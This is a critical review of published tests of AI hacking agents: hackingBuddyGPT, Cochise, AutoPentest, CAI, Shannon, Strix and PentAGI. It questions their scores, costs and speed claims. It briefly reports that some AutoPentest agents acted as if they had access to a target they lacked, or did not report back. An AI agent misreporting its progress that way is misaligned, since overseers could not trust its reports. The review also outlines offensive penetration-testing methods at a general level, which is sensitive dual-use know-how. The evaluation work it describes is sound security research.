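Happe, Jürgen Cito and Aaron Kaplan, who say they have a penetration-testing background, tested the loop in *LLMs as Hackers*. They built 12 virtual machines (simulated computers), each secure except for one deliberate configuration error. Three of the errors involve commands with excessive rights, one involves access to Docker, six involve weak or exposed passwords and keys, and two involve scheduled tasks. The team left out flaws in particular software versions because scanners often find those automatically, whereas testers often look for configuration errors by hand.

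For comparison, a professional with seven years' experience attacked the same 12 machines, with about five minutes for each and free use of the internet, and solved nine. One of the nine is doubtful because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine. Of two conventional automatic tools, one solved two machines and the other solved one.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and two sizes of Meta's Llama3, which users can run on their own hardware. In the main tests, each model had 60 rounds per machine. The "history" setting gives the model the raw record of earlier commands. The "summary" setting replaces the record with a list of known facts, which the model rewrites after every command.

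| Tester | Machines solved without hints (of 12) | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b, history | 0 | 2 |
| Llama3-70b, history | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, history | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, history | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, summary | 8 | 10 |
| Human professional | 9 | 11 |

The hints stand in for a checklist or an experienced colleague. Some only name a type of fault, such as a password the administrator might be reusing. Others are more specific, and those for the two scheduled-task machines name the exact file or folder. The team also tried generating hints automatically by running a conventional scan and having the model turn the output into three suggestions. This helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo solve only one more machine each.

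Summaries doubled GPT-4-Turbo's score, apparently because the model used them to list ideas for the next attack as well as facts. They didn't help the weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo also solved eight machines when it kept the raw history but had a much larger context window and 120 rounds. That run cost US$91.44, compared with US$12.32 for the run with summaries. Adding long extracts from an online hacking handbook was also expensive, and GPT-4-Turbo solved only five machines that way without hints.

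The results table gives one outcome per machine and setting, so a difference of one machine means little. Even the doubling from four solved machines to eight could be due to chance. The summary version solved the same four machines as the history version and four more. If the two settings were equally good, the four machines that only one of them solved would all go to the same setting one time in eight.

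The abstract calls GPT-4-Turbo's success rate of 33 to 83 percent comparable to the human's 75 percent, but the 83 percent includes hints and the 75 percent does not. A fairer comparison is 8 machines for GPT-4-Turbo against 9 for the human without hints, and 10 against 11 with them. The results are still close, but they compare the best of several configurations with one person in a hurry.

At July 2025 prices, the summary version cost $1.54 per solved machine. The human's work cost $5.89 per machine at a typical salary, or $17.67 at the rate the team assumed a client would pay. The $1.54 excludes the wages of whoever sets up the tool and reads its results.

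### Knowing the password and not using it

The models' most striking failures involved common sense. GPT-3.5-Turbo several times displayed a file containing the root password, and even searched the file for it, but never tried to log in with the password. Models also found passwords for other services but didn't test whether they worked for root, a check a human tester would normally make. They repeated nearly identical commands and often ignored error messages or wrote commands that hid them.

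Flaws that required waiting were especially hard. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo found a script that the machine regularly ran as root, and by round 21 it had altered the script to create an opening for itself. It tried to use the opening before the script ran again, so the attempt failed. It then spent the last 35 rounds examining other scheduled tasks and never went back to check. The human tester set up a notification for the same kind of event and waited for it.

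Llama3-8b, the smallest model, struggled even with the required reply format, following it in only 30 percent of its 720 rounds. The harness could repair enough of the other replies to raise the figure to 62 percent, but the model used about half of all its rounds to search for files, often repeating the same search in different words. The human tester had nearly the opposite difficulty from the models, recognising the scheduled-task flaws but struggling to find the right commands to exploit them.

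### Two years between versions

The first version of *LLMs as Hackers* appeared in October 2023, and the final version passed review in October 2025. According to Henke's summary of the earlier results in *AutoPentest* (2025), GPT-4 typically solved 75 to 100 percent of the test cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 25 to 50 percent, and two variants of Llama2 solved none. In the final version, GPT-4-Turbo solved 33 to 83 percent, GPT-3.5-Turbo 16 to 50 percent, and Llama3 up to 33 percent.

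Only the models for private hardware improved between the versions. Results for OpenAI's models dropped, but GPT-4-Turbo had replaced GPT-4, and the new range covers many settings, including some that worked badly. The drop therefore does not show that OpenAI's models got worse, and the two papers cannot be used to establish a trend. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the final version passed review, so the results were already out of date as a measure of the best models.

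### Cochise: a planner and an executor on a Windows network

Happe and Cito (2025) built Cochise to test whether an agent can combine findings from several computers, which a test on a single vulnerable machine can't show. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, they ran it on GOAD, the practice Windows network. The test simulates an "assumed breach", in which the tester starts inside the company's network and tries to gain control of it. Companies commission such tests because they expect an attacker to get inside eventually.

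Cochise combines hackingBuddyGPT's loop with PentestGPT's task tree. Its planner, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o1, maintains the tree and chooses the next task. Its executor, which uses the cheaper GPT-4o, writes commands and reads the results for at most ten rounds, then returns a summary and a record of its commands. The planner updates the tree, and the executor starts the next task with an empty memory. The tree is the planner's only memory, so a user can save it and resume the test later.

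The agent got some help from its instructions, which included a list of possible usernames, of the kind a tester might gather from public sources, and advice on the syntax of several programs. The instructions also excluded one slow vulnerability scanner, because the model had tried to install it in early trials and its database would have taken hours to download.

Happe and Cito let Cochise run for two hours at a time and planned to stop when two runs in a row found nothing new, which happened after six runs. They counted an account as compromised only if Cochise obtained its password in readable form or successfully used a stolen login token. Anything less, such as a scrambled password it had not yet cracked, counted as a lead. Human testers read the logs to decide how to classify each result.

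Cochise compromised at least one account in each of its six runs, and five different accounts in total. It averaged 1.8 compromised accounts and 6.5 unused leads per run. These accounts are footholds, but the paper does not report that Cochise took control of a domain, which is the usual aim of an assumed-breach test. When Deng and colleagues later ran Cochise on GOAD, it took over one host with GPT-4o and two with newer models.

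Some of Cochise's work went beyond what a conventional scanner does. It read files in shared folders and extracted login details from a script it found there. It also linked the usernames to *Game of Thrones* and suggested passwords to match. Happe and Cito looked for signs that the models had memorised GOAD, such as using one of its passwords before finding it, and saw none. This check would not detect subtler memorisation, such as of which kinds of attack work there.

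On average, 35.9 percent of the commands were invalid. One password-cracking program failed in 94 percent of its uses, mostly because the input was in the wrong format. The executor could often repair a command when the error message was clear, but it did not retain the fix after the task ended. The planner also caused failures. It sometimes assigned the executor a scrambled password to crack without supplying the password, so the executor had to search for it or capture it again. In every run, the planner also reissued at least one task more than five times in a row. Happe and Cito point out that human testers do this too.

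An average run cost $23.16, and 94 percent of the spending went on the planner. The paper's main cost figure, $17.47 per compromised account, is the average of the six runs' separate ratios. Dividing the total of $138.93 by all 11 compromises gives $12.63, but the runs compromised only five different accounts, at about $27.80 each. Happe and Cito compare the running cost of $11.58 an hour with the $100 to $300 that testing firms charge. No human tester attacked GOAD under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each would achieve in an hour.

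### AutoPentest and the value of a weak result

Julius Henke developed AutoPentest while at the University of Amsterdam and SURF, the Dutch IT cooperative for education and research. He ran his experiments in June 2024 and published them in May 2025. The tool runs its own commands but is more elaborate than hackingBuddyGPT. It scans the target, looks up known vulnerabilities in a public database and passes the results to a planner. A supervisor then assigns each step of the plan to one of eight specialised agents, such as one for enumeration or privilege escalation. These agents can search the web and consult a library of security documents. By default, a human approves each command, though Henke rarely refused one, and only for safety reasons.

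Henke tested AutoPentest with GPT-4o on three Linux machines that Hack The Box rates as easy. He chose machines released in November 2023, a month after the model's training data ended, and checked that the agents did not look up solutions online. He compared AutoPentest with ChatGPT using the same model, where a person ran each suggested command and pasted the output back without comment, much as in the first PentestGPT study. Each method had two hours per machine and could restart if it made no progress for 20 minutes. Henke counted the sub-tasks completed in the best run.

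| Machine | Sub-tasks | ChatGPT by hand | AutoPentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devvortex | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| Broker | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Codify | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 63 | 12 | 13 |

Neither method came close to solving a machine. AutoPentest often identified the right next step but could not carry out the exploit. Some agents repeated a task without reporting back, and others acted as if they had access to the target when they did not. The ten runs cost $96.20 in total. One run cost $41.10 because an agent kept repeating failed commands while its record grew longer and more expensive to process.

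Henke describes AutoPentest as slightly ahead, but it completed 13 of the 63 sub-tasks, only one more than GPT-4o did with a chat window and a person to copy text. That is effectively a tie, so the planner, the specialists and the document library added little. The result also suggests that more elaborate harnesses would not have helped much on these machines while the model remained bad at exploitation.

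Matching the manual method's score is still something of an achievement, because AutoPentest did the copying itself. Henke compares AutoPentest's cost of $96.20 with $20 for a month of ChatGPT, but the manual method also took up to six hours of a person's time. If AutoPentest could run safely without anyone approving its commands, it might be cheaper even with the same score.

### Whether a stranger could repeat the tests

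All three projects published their code and stated their costs, but they differ in what else an outsider can check.

| | hackingBuddyGPT | Cochise | AutoPentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the code | Test machines and logs | Logs and analysis | Prompts and list of sub-tasks |
| Runs reported | One outcome per machine and setting | Six | Ten, with the best per machine counted |
| Costs | For each setting | For each run | For each run |
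| Comparison | One professional and two automatic tools | Hourly rates only | ChatGPT by hand |
| Target | Built locally by a script | GOAD, free to download | Commercial platform |

hackingBuddyGPT is the easiest to repeat. A script builds a fresh copy of each machine and deletes it after the run, and the documentation, HackingBuddyGPT's *LLMs x Security*, has step-by-step guides to setting up the tool. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. The main weakness is the lack of repeated runs, which a stranger could supply fairly cheaply.

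For Cochise, Happe and Cito name the exact versions of their program and of both models. A reader who doubts that an account was compromised can look up the commands in the logs. Repeating the experiment is harder because the developers of the GOAD network keep adding vulnerabilities, OpenAI may withdraw the old models, and someone would have to judge the new logs by hand. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), by other researchers, cites the Cochise paper and tests a harness called NeuroSploit on GOAD.

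AutoPentest's results are the hardest of the three to check. Henke announces no release of run logs in the paper, and private copies of the machines require a paid subscription. A newer model may also have learned from solutions published after November 2023, so a rerun with one would lose the main strength of Henke's design.

Happe's team faces a similar problem because it published its logs. They contain successful attacks on the 12 Linux machines, and a future model may train on them. A clean test of such a model would require new flaws, though the team's scripts make it fairly easy to add machines.

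## CAI: a company's open framework measured in hacking competitions

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is a framework for building hacking agents, made by Alias Robotics, a robot-security company in Vitoria-Gasteiz, Spain. Its best-known results come from live contests in which other organisations wrote the tasks and kept the score, whereas PentestGPT and hackingBuddyGPT were scored mostly on practice machines that their own developers chose or built. Alias Robotics announced CAI on 11 April 2025 and followed it seven weeks later with its own language model, alias0. The company used a later model, alias1, in the contests it entered that autumn.

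### How CAI is put together

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes six main components. Each agent has its own role and tools, such as tools for running commands, searching the web or editing code. Agents pass work to one another through handoffs, and a pattern sets which agents take part and how work moves between them. The ready-made patterns include one for attacking, one for defending and one for finding flaws in web applications. An agent works in turns, each made up of one or more rounds of reasoning and tool use. A turn ends when the agent finds nothing more to do or a person steps in.

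The sixth component is that person, who can interrupt at any time with a keystroke. If an agent testing the imaginary library's server started guessing passwords, for example, the tester could stop it, point it to the catalogue pages and let it continue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this human role a cornerstone of the design and consider fully autonomous systems premature.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the first author, also co-wrote the original PentestGPT paper. *Cybersecurity AI*, the December paper on five contests (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), states that CAI derives from PentestGPT and grew out of doctoral research. A copy of CAI's README lists PentestGPT among CAI's achievements, although Deng and Liu led that work. The two projects seem to share a researcher and a line of research more than a design. CAI's six components do not include PentestGPT's task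 tree, and the April paper credits OpenAI's Swarm library for the original agent principles.

### Where "11 times faster" comes from

In April, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claimed that CAI was on average 11 times faster than humans and 156 times cheaper. On each of 54 exercises, they compared the best human with CAI's best combination of model and pattern, which was allowed 100 calls to the model.

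The factor of 11 is the ratio of two totals, so a few very long human times can dominate it. For exercises from Hack The Box, the human time is the "first blood", the time of the first player to solve the task. On SpookyPass, a reverse-engineering task rated very easy, CAI took 19 seconds and the human record is 417,540 seconds, almost five days. Two very easy forensics tasks have human records of about 55 hours each, only a minute apart. These times probably include periods when nobody was working on the tasks, since the fastest player is unlikely to have spent days on a beginner's puzzle.

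| Exercises included | Best humans (seconds) | CAI (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,278,068 | 112,506 | 11.4 |
| Without the three very easy tasks above | 461,948 | 112,371 | 4.1 |
| Without reverse engineering, forensics and robotics | 151,518 | 111,125 | 1.4 |

The last row leaves out the three categories that make up 88 percent of the human time. The human time for robotics is exactly three and a half days, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. The claim that CAI was up to 3,600 times faster than humans comes from one of the two 55-hour forensics tasks. Across the 29 Hack The Box exercises with individual times, the median ratio of human time to CAI time is about 1.5.

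Eleven of those 29 are complete machines, and humans were faster on ten of them. CAI took 27 hours in total, against 16 for the human records. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that players compete much harder on machines than on the small tasks, which makes the machines the more realistic benchmark. They add that several copies of CAI working in parallel could solve all the machines within six hours. But the 16 hours is also a sum of separate records, and human players working in parallel would have finished in 6 hours and 16 minutes, the longest single record.

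The speed tables give completion times but not the number of failures. A separate test ran seven models on 23 tasks, using the same simple agent with one tool for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 tasks, o3-mini solved 14, and the weakest model, a small version of Qwen2.5, solved eight. The time ratios in that test cover only the tasks each model solved. People also helped CAI with some of the Hack The Box exercises. On hard machines, it typically got 80 to 90 percent of the way alone on a first run, and it tackled the "insane" level with help.

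The problem with the human times also affects the cost claim. The human total of $17,218 counts every hour of recorded time at $48.54, so SpookyPass alone contributes about $5,630. CAI's total of $109 covers only model fees, not the wages of the researcher who supervised it. Without the three dominant categories, the human cost is $2,039 and CAI's is about $100, a ratio of about 20. The saving is still large if the supervision took little time.

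The company also tried CAI on bug bounties, programmes in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Within a week, a group of mostly inexperienced users reported six findings and three professionals reported four. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that CAI lets non-professionals find significant bugs at rates comparable to experts, but the organisations' responses give little support for this. Of the inexperienced group's six reports, two were duplicates of earlier reports, one was merely informative and one was rejected, and the table shows a single acknowledgement for the other two. Three of the professionals' reports were awaiting assessment and the fourth was out of scope. The trial also had no comparison group working without CAI.

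### Five contests in 2025

All five contests consisted of separate tasks worth points, a format known as Jeopardy-style.

| Contest | Subject | Teams | Solved by CAI | Final rank | Model | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, 14–16 March | Cryptography and reverse engineering | 403 registered, 158 scored | 19 of 20 tasks | 20th, first among AI teams | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Minimal supervision |
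| Cyber Apocalypse, 21–26 March | General | 8,129 registered, 3,994 scored | 20 of 62 tasks | 859th | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People could step in |
| Dragos OT CTF, 29–31 October | Industrial control systems | More than 1,000 | 32 of 34 tasks | 6th | alias1, occasionally others | Fetched tasks, submitted flags, gave minimal hints |
| Pointer Overflow, 14 September–16 November | General | 635 | 58 tasks | 21st | alias1 with support models | People could step in |
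| Neurogrid, 20–24 November | General | 156 AI teams registered, 120 took part | 41 of 45 flags | 1st among AI teams | alias1 with support models | People could step in |

The March results have the best outside confirmation, because the organisers published them. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* how their group, Palisade Research, ran the AI vs. Humans contest with Hack The Box. They picked tasks that an agent could solve on its own computer and aimed for a difficulty at which an earlier agent of theirs would solve about half. The tasks were too easy to separate the leading agents by score. Four agents solved 19 of the 20, and CAI was the fastest of them. Its makers had spent about 500 hours developing it. One of the other three had taken 17 hours to prepare, and another was Claude Code with a prompt for solving contest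 tasks.

Cyber Apocalypse separated them more clearly. About two thirds of its tasks required contact with outside machines. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which was not built to handle that, solved five tasks to CAI's 20. CAI's harness gave it an advantage here, but over a rival that was not equipped for most of the tasks. CAI had solved 19 tasks in the first contest, held a week earlier with a different set of tasks. In December, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues presented the rise from 19 flags in the first contest to 30 in the second as a sign of rapid improvement, but the first contest had only 20 flags to win.

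Alias Robotics stopped CAI after three hours in both March contests. By then CAI had reached 22nd place in Cyber Apocalypse, and the December paper prominently reports such peak ranks alongside the final ones. An early rank makes any team that starts at full speed look better than it is, since many rivals have barely begun.

CAI was in first place between hours seven and eight of the Dragos contest. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that it reached 10,000 points 37 percent faster than the five best human teams, based on its rate of 1,846 points an hour and the mean of the five teams' rates. The advantage falls to 18 percent without one team that started very slowly but finished second overall. CAI reached 10,000 points 9.8 minutes, or 3 percent, sooner than the fastest human team.

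CAI solved its last Dragos task after 20 hours, and the company suspended it 24 hours into the 48-hour competition. Only the top three teams solved one of the two remaining tasks, and no team solved the other, so the pause may have made little difference to CAI's result. CAI also took every available hint, and each hint carried a points deduction. The published scores leave out these deductions, which probably explains why two teams with the same listed score finished ahead of CAI even though CAI reached that score first.

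The company entered CAI in the Pointer Overflow competition on day 51 of 64, and it scored 11,500 of 16,000 possible points in 24 hours of running time. The company calculates that CAI would have reached the maximum after about 80 hours, compared with 31 to 54 days for the leading human teams. This assumes CAI would have solved the remaining quarter of the tasks as quickly as the others, and the human figure counts calendar days rather than hours of work.

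### The 41 flags at Neurogrid

The figure of 41 out of 45 flags comes from the company's December paper. A competitor's account, *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), supports the total of 45 and makes CAI's score plausible. It reports that an agent called BoxPwnr finished fifth with 38 flags. Three flags therefore separated first place from fifth, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe CAI's performance as absolute dominance. The company also claims a top prize of $50,000, while 0ca describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams.

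CAI placed first among the AI teams at Neurogrid. The event also had a human competition, with 1,337 registered teams according to Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' agents worked with human oversight. For example, 0ca restarted the conversation whenever BoxPwnr's coding assistants gave up.

The December paper's most striking comparison with humans is wrong. In their conclusions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that CAI worked 20 times faster than human teams, because it scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes and humans needed more than 24 hours. Their own account of the contest attributes the 24 hours to 0ca's agent, so the figure compares two AI systems. They still use it to warn industrial plant operators about attackers working at 20 times human speed.

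### What a live contest can and cannot measure

A live contest avoids several weaknesses of a fixed benchmark. The tasks are new, so memorised solutions are of little use, and an outsider keeps score. Human teams attempt the same tasks at the same time, so their results give a sense of how hard the tasks are.

Petrov and Volkov's estimate makes better use of this last advantage than any speed ratio does. For Cyber Apocalypse, they measured human effort from when a participant first opened a task to when they submitted the flag, which leaves out the time before they started but includes any breaks afterwards. They estimated that AI agents have a 50% chance of solving a task that takes a median participant about one hour.

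CAI had only one run in each contest, however, so nobody knows how much its rank would change in a second. The difficulty and the opposing teams also vary between events. Its percentile depends on which teams are counted, and at Cyber Apocalypse it finished in the top 11 percent of registered teams but the top 22 percent of those that solved anything. The company also changed the model, the running time and the amount of human help across the five contests. The results show that CAI could compete with good teams throughout 2025, but not how fast it improved.

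In December, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called Jeopardy-style contests "a solved game" for well-engineered agents and urged a switch to contests in which teams attack others while defending their own systems. They conceded that winning contests does not guarantee results in real networks. Calling the contests solved was premature at the highest level. At a 2026 Hack The Box event, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, though 17 of the top 25 finishers used agents, mostly alongside strong human players (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

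### Switching models and the 98 percent saving

The December paper credits CAI's success across all five contests to alias1, although the March entries ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the newer design, alias1 does most of the work and calls in a stronger model when it seems unsure. The harness calculates this uncertainty from two signals:

Hp = log(perplexity) / log(V)

Hc = −c log(c) − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

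E = 1 / (0.7/Hp + 0.3/Hc)

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was when choosing its words. It equals 1 when the model gave every word it chose full probability, and it rises as those probabilities fall. V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and c is the model's own estimate, between 0 and 1, of its confidence about the task. E combines perplexity and c. When E indicates trouble, a support model takes over for k calls, and then alias1 resumes.

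The formula gives almost no weight to the model's stated confidence. In the session that the paper illustrates, average perplexity was 1.21, which makes Hp about 0.017 with a vocabulary of 100,000. E is then 0.0231 at a stated confidence of 90 percent and 0.0234 at 50 percent. The paper also describes the trigger inconsistently. In the main text, the switch happens when E rises above a threshold, but in a figure caption it happens when E falls below one.

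Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that this arrangement cuts the cost of a billion tokens, roughly a month of continuous work, from $5,940 with Claude Opus 4.5 alone to $119. Their projected cost is exactly k percent of the original for k values of 2, 5, 10 and 20, which means they assume the support model handles k calls in every hundred. They also count alias1 as free because customers pay for it by subscription. Including the subscription would leave a saving of around 90 percent, but only if the support model is needed that rarely.

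### Automation and autonomy

In *Cybersecurity AI*, a June essay with the same main title as the December paper, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) warned against confusing automation with autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks, whereas an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. Buyers who mistake automation for autonomy may cut back human oversight where they need it. The essay adapts the scale used for self-driving cars, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (no human needed under any conditions). The original PentestGPT is at Level 2. CAI aims for Level 4, but Mayoral-Vilches calls it semi-autonomous in practice and thinks Level 5 may never be practical.

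The essay's main example is XBOW, which advertised a fully autonomous tester while its staff reviewed findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that any required human click limits a system to Level 3. XBOW is a competitor, but the standard is sensible and applies equally to CAI. At the Dragos contest four months later, people had to fetch the tasks and submit the flags, so CAI's entry was Level 3 at most. The November paper on the contest describes the operation as "not fully autonomous". The December paper is much less cautious and describes autonomous agents defeating elite human teams.

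### Licence and commercial interest

CAI's code is public, but its licence is more restrictive than a standard open-source licence. The April paper mentions an "MIT license for research purposes", which is a contradiction, because the standard MIT licence allows any use. According to its documentation, Alias Robotics makes CAI free for research but requires a separate licence for professional or commercial work, such as testing a paying client's network. Ecosyste.ms listed the licence as "other" in September 2025.

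Alias Robotics' *CAI* describes a paid edition that costs 350 a month and includes a commercial licence, the alias models and features at least six months ahead of the free version. High contest ranks help to sell that subscription, as does the claim that alias1 makes expensive models mostly unnecessary. The company also decides which contests to enter, when to stop and which figures to put in an abstract, and it consistently favours peak ranks and the largest ratios.

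Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI to their March contest, and none accepted. Alias Robotics volunteered for this outside scoring without an invitation. Its papers also include most of the numbers needed to correct their headline claims, including the slow results on full machines. Repeating the autumn contests would be harder because they relied on a model that the company offers by subscription, and users of the free edition may be running older software.

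## PentAGI, Strix and Shannon: published scores and outside tests

The developers of PentAGI, Strix and Shannon have relied more on their own documentation to report scores than Alias Robotics, which let contest organisers score CAI. The best-known figure in that documentation is Shannon's score of 100 out of 104 tasks on a version of the XBOW benchmark. Several outsiders have since tested the tools on applications they chose themselves. The testers' rankings disagree, largely because they used different models and counted different things.

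### Shared memory, a browser and the source code

PentAGI's specialist agents share a memory. According to the project's README, vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, the harness stores every command and its output in a database that agents can search by meaning. The database turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar subjects. An agent looking for a way to log in to the imaginary library's server could find an earlier note about staff accounts, even if it never mentions logging in. A second database records how findings relate to one another, and the harness summarises older messages when a conversation grows too long.

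PentAGI also has two features for supervising its agents, both off by default. A "mentor" agent reviews the work when another agent repeats the same tool call five times or makes ten calls in total, and a planner writes out three to seven steps before a specialist begins. PentAGI always applies a fixed limit, normally 100 tool calls for the main agents and 20 for the supporting ones.

Strix focuses on web applications. The University of Nebraska Omaha's *Strix Review* dates its release to August 2025. Strix's agents have a command line, a place to write and run Python programs, a browser and an intercepting proxy. The browser shows an agent the site as a visitor would see it, while the proxy shows the underlying requests and lets the agent change them. When an agent suspects a flaw, it tries to build a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Strix can test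 a site with or without its source code, and developers can set it to check each proposed change to their software.

Shannon always needs the target's source code. Keygraph's *Shannon* describes five phases. In the first two, Shannon scans the target, reads its code and explores the running site to map the places where an outsider can send it data. In the third, five agents work in parallel, each looking for one class of flaw, such as faulty logins or missing permission checks. In the fourth, other agents try to exploit each suspected flaw on the running site, and in the fifth, an agent writes the report.

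For the library, Shannon might find in the code that the server doesn't check who is asking before it displays a borrower's record. An agent would then request a record from the live site as a stranger, and Shannon would report the flaw only if the record came back. Keygraph calls this rule "no exploit, no report". It excludes problems that Shannon cannot demonstrate by attacking, such as outdated third-party components and many insecure settings. The free edition, Shannon Lite, also doesn't test for business logic flaws, such as one that lets a customer order a negative number of items. Keygraph sells those tests in Shannon Pro.

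### What the developers claim

Strix's developers promise "Real validation with PoCs, not false positives" (a PoC is a proof of concept). The README gives no benchmark score to support this, and neither does the August 2026 version from Strix, which contrasts the tool with "legacy vulnerability scanners". A proof of concept is useful evidence that an action worked, but it doesn't establish that the action exposes a vulnerability. For example, an agent could demonstrate that strangers can read a library's catalogue, but reporting this as a vulnerability would be wrong because the catalogue is meant to be public.

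vxcontrol claims that supervision doubled the quality of PentAGI's results with Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model that users can run on their own hardware. The price was two to three times as much running time and text processing. vxcontrol says that "quality" covers completeness, accuracy and the range of attacks tried, but it attaches no number of runs or targets to the claim. The comparison is also between two settings of PentAGI, so it says nothing about how PentAGI compares with other tools.

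Keygraph reports that Shannon found more than 20 vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a well-known practice application, and about 15 serious ones in each of two others. It does not compare these counts with the total number of flaws in each application. Shannon's XBOW score is out of 104 tasks, and Keygraph published the logs and reports for all of them.

### Shannon's 100 out of 104

Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* compares Shannon's 96.15 percent with about 85 percent for leading AI agents and expert humans. The 85 percent comes from an XBOW experiment in which five professional testers attempted the 104 tasks. The best tester scored 85 percent in 40 hours, and XBOW's own product matched that score in 28 minutes.

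XBOW's figure comes from black-box testing, whereas Shannon could read the source code. Keygraph made the white-box test harder by removing hints from the code that could give away the vulnerabilities, including comments, descriptive variable and file names, and application titles. This made the test fairer but not equivalent to a black-box one, because many of those hints were visible only to someone with the source code. Keygraph says the results are "not apples-to-apples", though it published a chart comparing them.

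Keygraph also adapted Shannon to extract flags, because the tool is normally meant to confirm an exploit. The write-up does not state how many attempts Shannon had at each task.

Keygraph's account of the four failures is more informative than the score because it shows that Shannon noticed at least part of the problem each time. In one task, Shannon found a vulnerability in the way the site built its pages but dismissed it as a false positive. In another, it found that the site could be made to load a file but mistook the type of flaw and tried the wrong technique. In a third, it wrongly concluded that a program function could not run system commands, and it also failed to set up a server it needed. In the fourth, it recognised the flaw but abandoned an approach that would have worked. The "no exploit, no report" rule reduces false alarms partly by leaving out uncertain findings, so on a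 client's application, findings like these would have been missing from the report without the client knowing.

### How others reached 100 percent

Other developers have reported similar scores under different conditions. FireCompass also solved 100 of the 104 tasks on the first attempt, but by black-box testing on the original benchmark. It solved the other four when it retried them, so its score is 96 percent without retries and 100 percent with them. PentestGPT's version 2 reached 91 percent in the best of three trials.

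Transilience is a set of written instructions and agents for Claude Code. Its developers claim it solved all 104 tasks on "a published CTF benchmark", which is almost certainly XBOW's given the number. Cankurt reports that it started from a baseline of 89.4 percent, or 93 tasks. The project's description on Vibe Index, a catalogue of add-ons for coding assistants, attributes the perfect score to "iterative skill refinement". The developers therefore seem to have tested and revised the instructions repeatedly until the tool solved the last 11 tasks. This is a normal way to improve a tool, but the final score shows how well the instructions fit those tasks. A fair test would use tasks that played no part in the revisions.

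According to the description, the improvements also carried over to Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models. That would suggest the instructions don't depend on a single model, but not that they work on unfamiliar applications. Neither Cankurt nor the catalogue gives the number of attempts per task, so the 104 could also include retries.

Cobalt, another vendor, reports solving 103 tasks in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, but says the score "doesn't actually matter" because the benchmark covers only a small part of a tester's work. Even on the work it does cover, the leading tools score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely separate them. A difference of three or four tasks could come from access to source code, retries or tuning, as well as from faulty tasks or solutions the models had memorised.

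### Escape's test on one online shop

Escape, which sells automated security testing, compared its own product with four others in early April 2026. Escape's *Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools* describes the target, Duck Store, a deliberately vulnerable online shop with 20 known flaws, several of them in business logic, such as discount abuse and negative quantities. Each tool received the shop's address, a description of its programming interface and two sets of login details. Shannon also received the source code. A flaw counted only if the tool exploited it or gave a clear, repeatable demonstration of it.

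| Tool | Model | Flaws found (of 20) | False findings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Several, proprietary | 15 (75%) | 1 | 4 hours |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 (70%) | 1 | 10 minutes |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 (45%) | 1 | 4 hours |
| Shannon | DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 (30%) | 2 | 6 hours |
| Strix | DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 2 hours |

The counts in the table are inferred from the false-positive rates that Escape published. Shannon reported only one more false finding than Escape, although its rate was 25 percent and Escape's was 6.25 percent.

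Escape concludes that buyers should evaluate the harness first and the model second, because three tools with the same model found nine, six and one flaws. The test cannot support this, because Claude Code had no security harness and found more flaws than any of the three, which could equally suggest that the model matters most. DeepSeek was also a poor choice for Shannon, which Keygraph builds on Anthropic's software for agents and tests mainly with Claude models. Keygraph labels other providers "experimental and unsupported" and warns that they may fail as early as the reconnaissance phase.

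Escape acknowledges that each tool ran only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. Its product's lead over Claude Code, 15 flaws to 14, could easily be due to chance. Escape says its product found three flaws that no other tool did, so Claude Code found at most 12 of the same flaws and at least two that Escape's product missed. Together they found at least 17.

Escape had an obvious interest in the result and published no configuration for its own product. Its article describes the shop as running locally, but the example request for one of the flaws that only Escape found went to a copy on Escape's own website. The article also says all five tools caught a database flaw, then says Shannon missed it. These may be harmless slips, but the test is weak evidence of which tool is better because it covered a single application, chosen by one of the competitors and tested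 once with unequal models.

### Eighteen models in the same harness

A blog test published the same month reversed Escape's comparison by keeping the tool fixed and changing the model. For *Agentic AI pentesting with Strix*, the pseudonymous blogger theartificialq spent close to a hundred hours running Strix 0.8.3 with 18 models. The target was a private server with two web applications: a simple blog that the tester had built with AI help, and a well-known program with a published vulnerability. Together, the applications had 14 flaws. Strix received the server's address and a page of instructions, but no source code.

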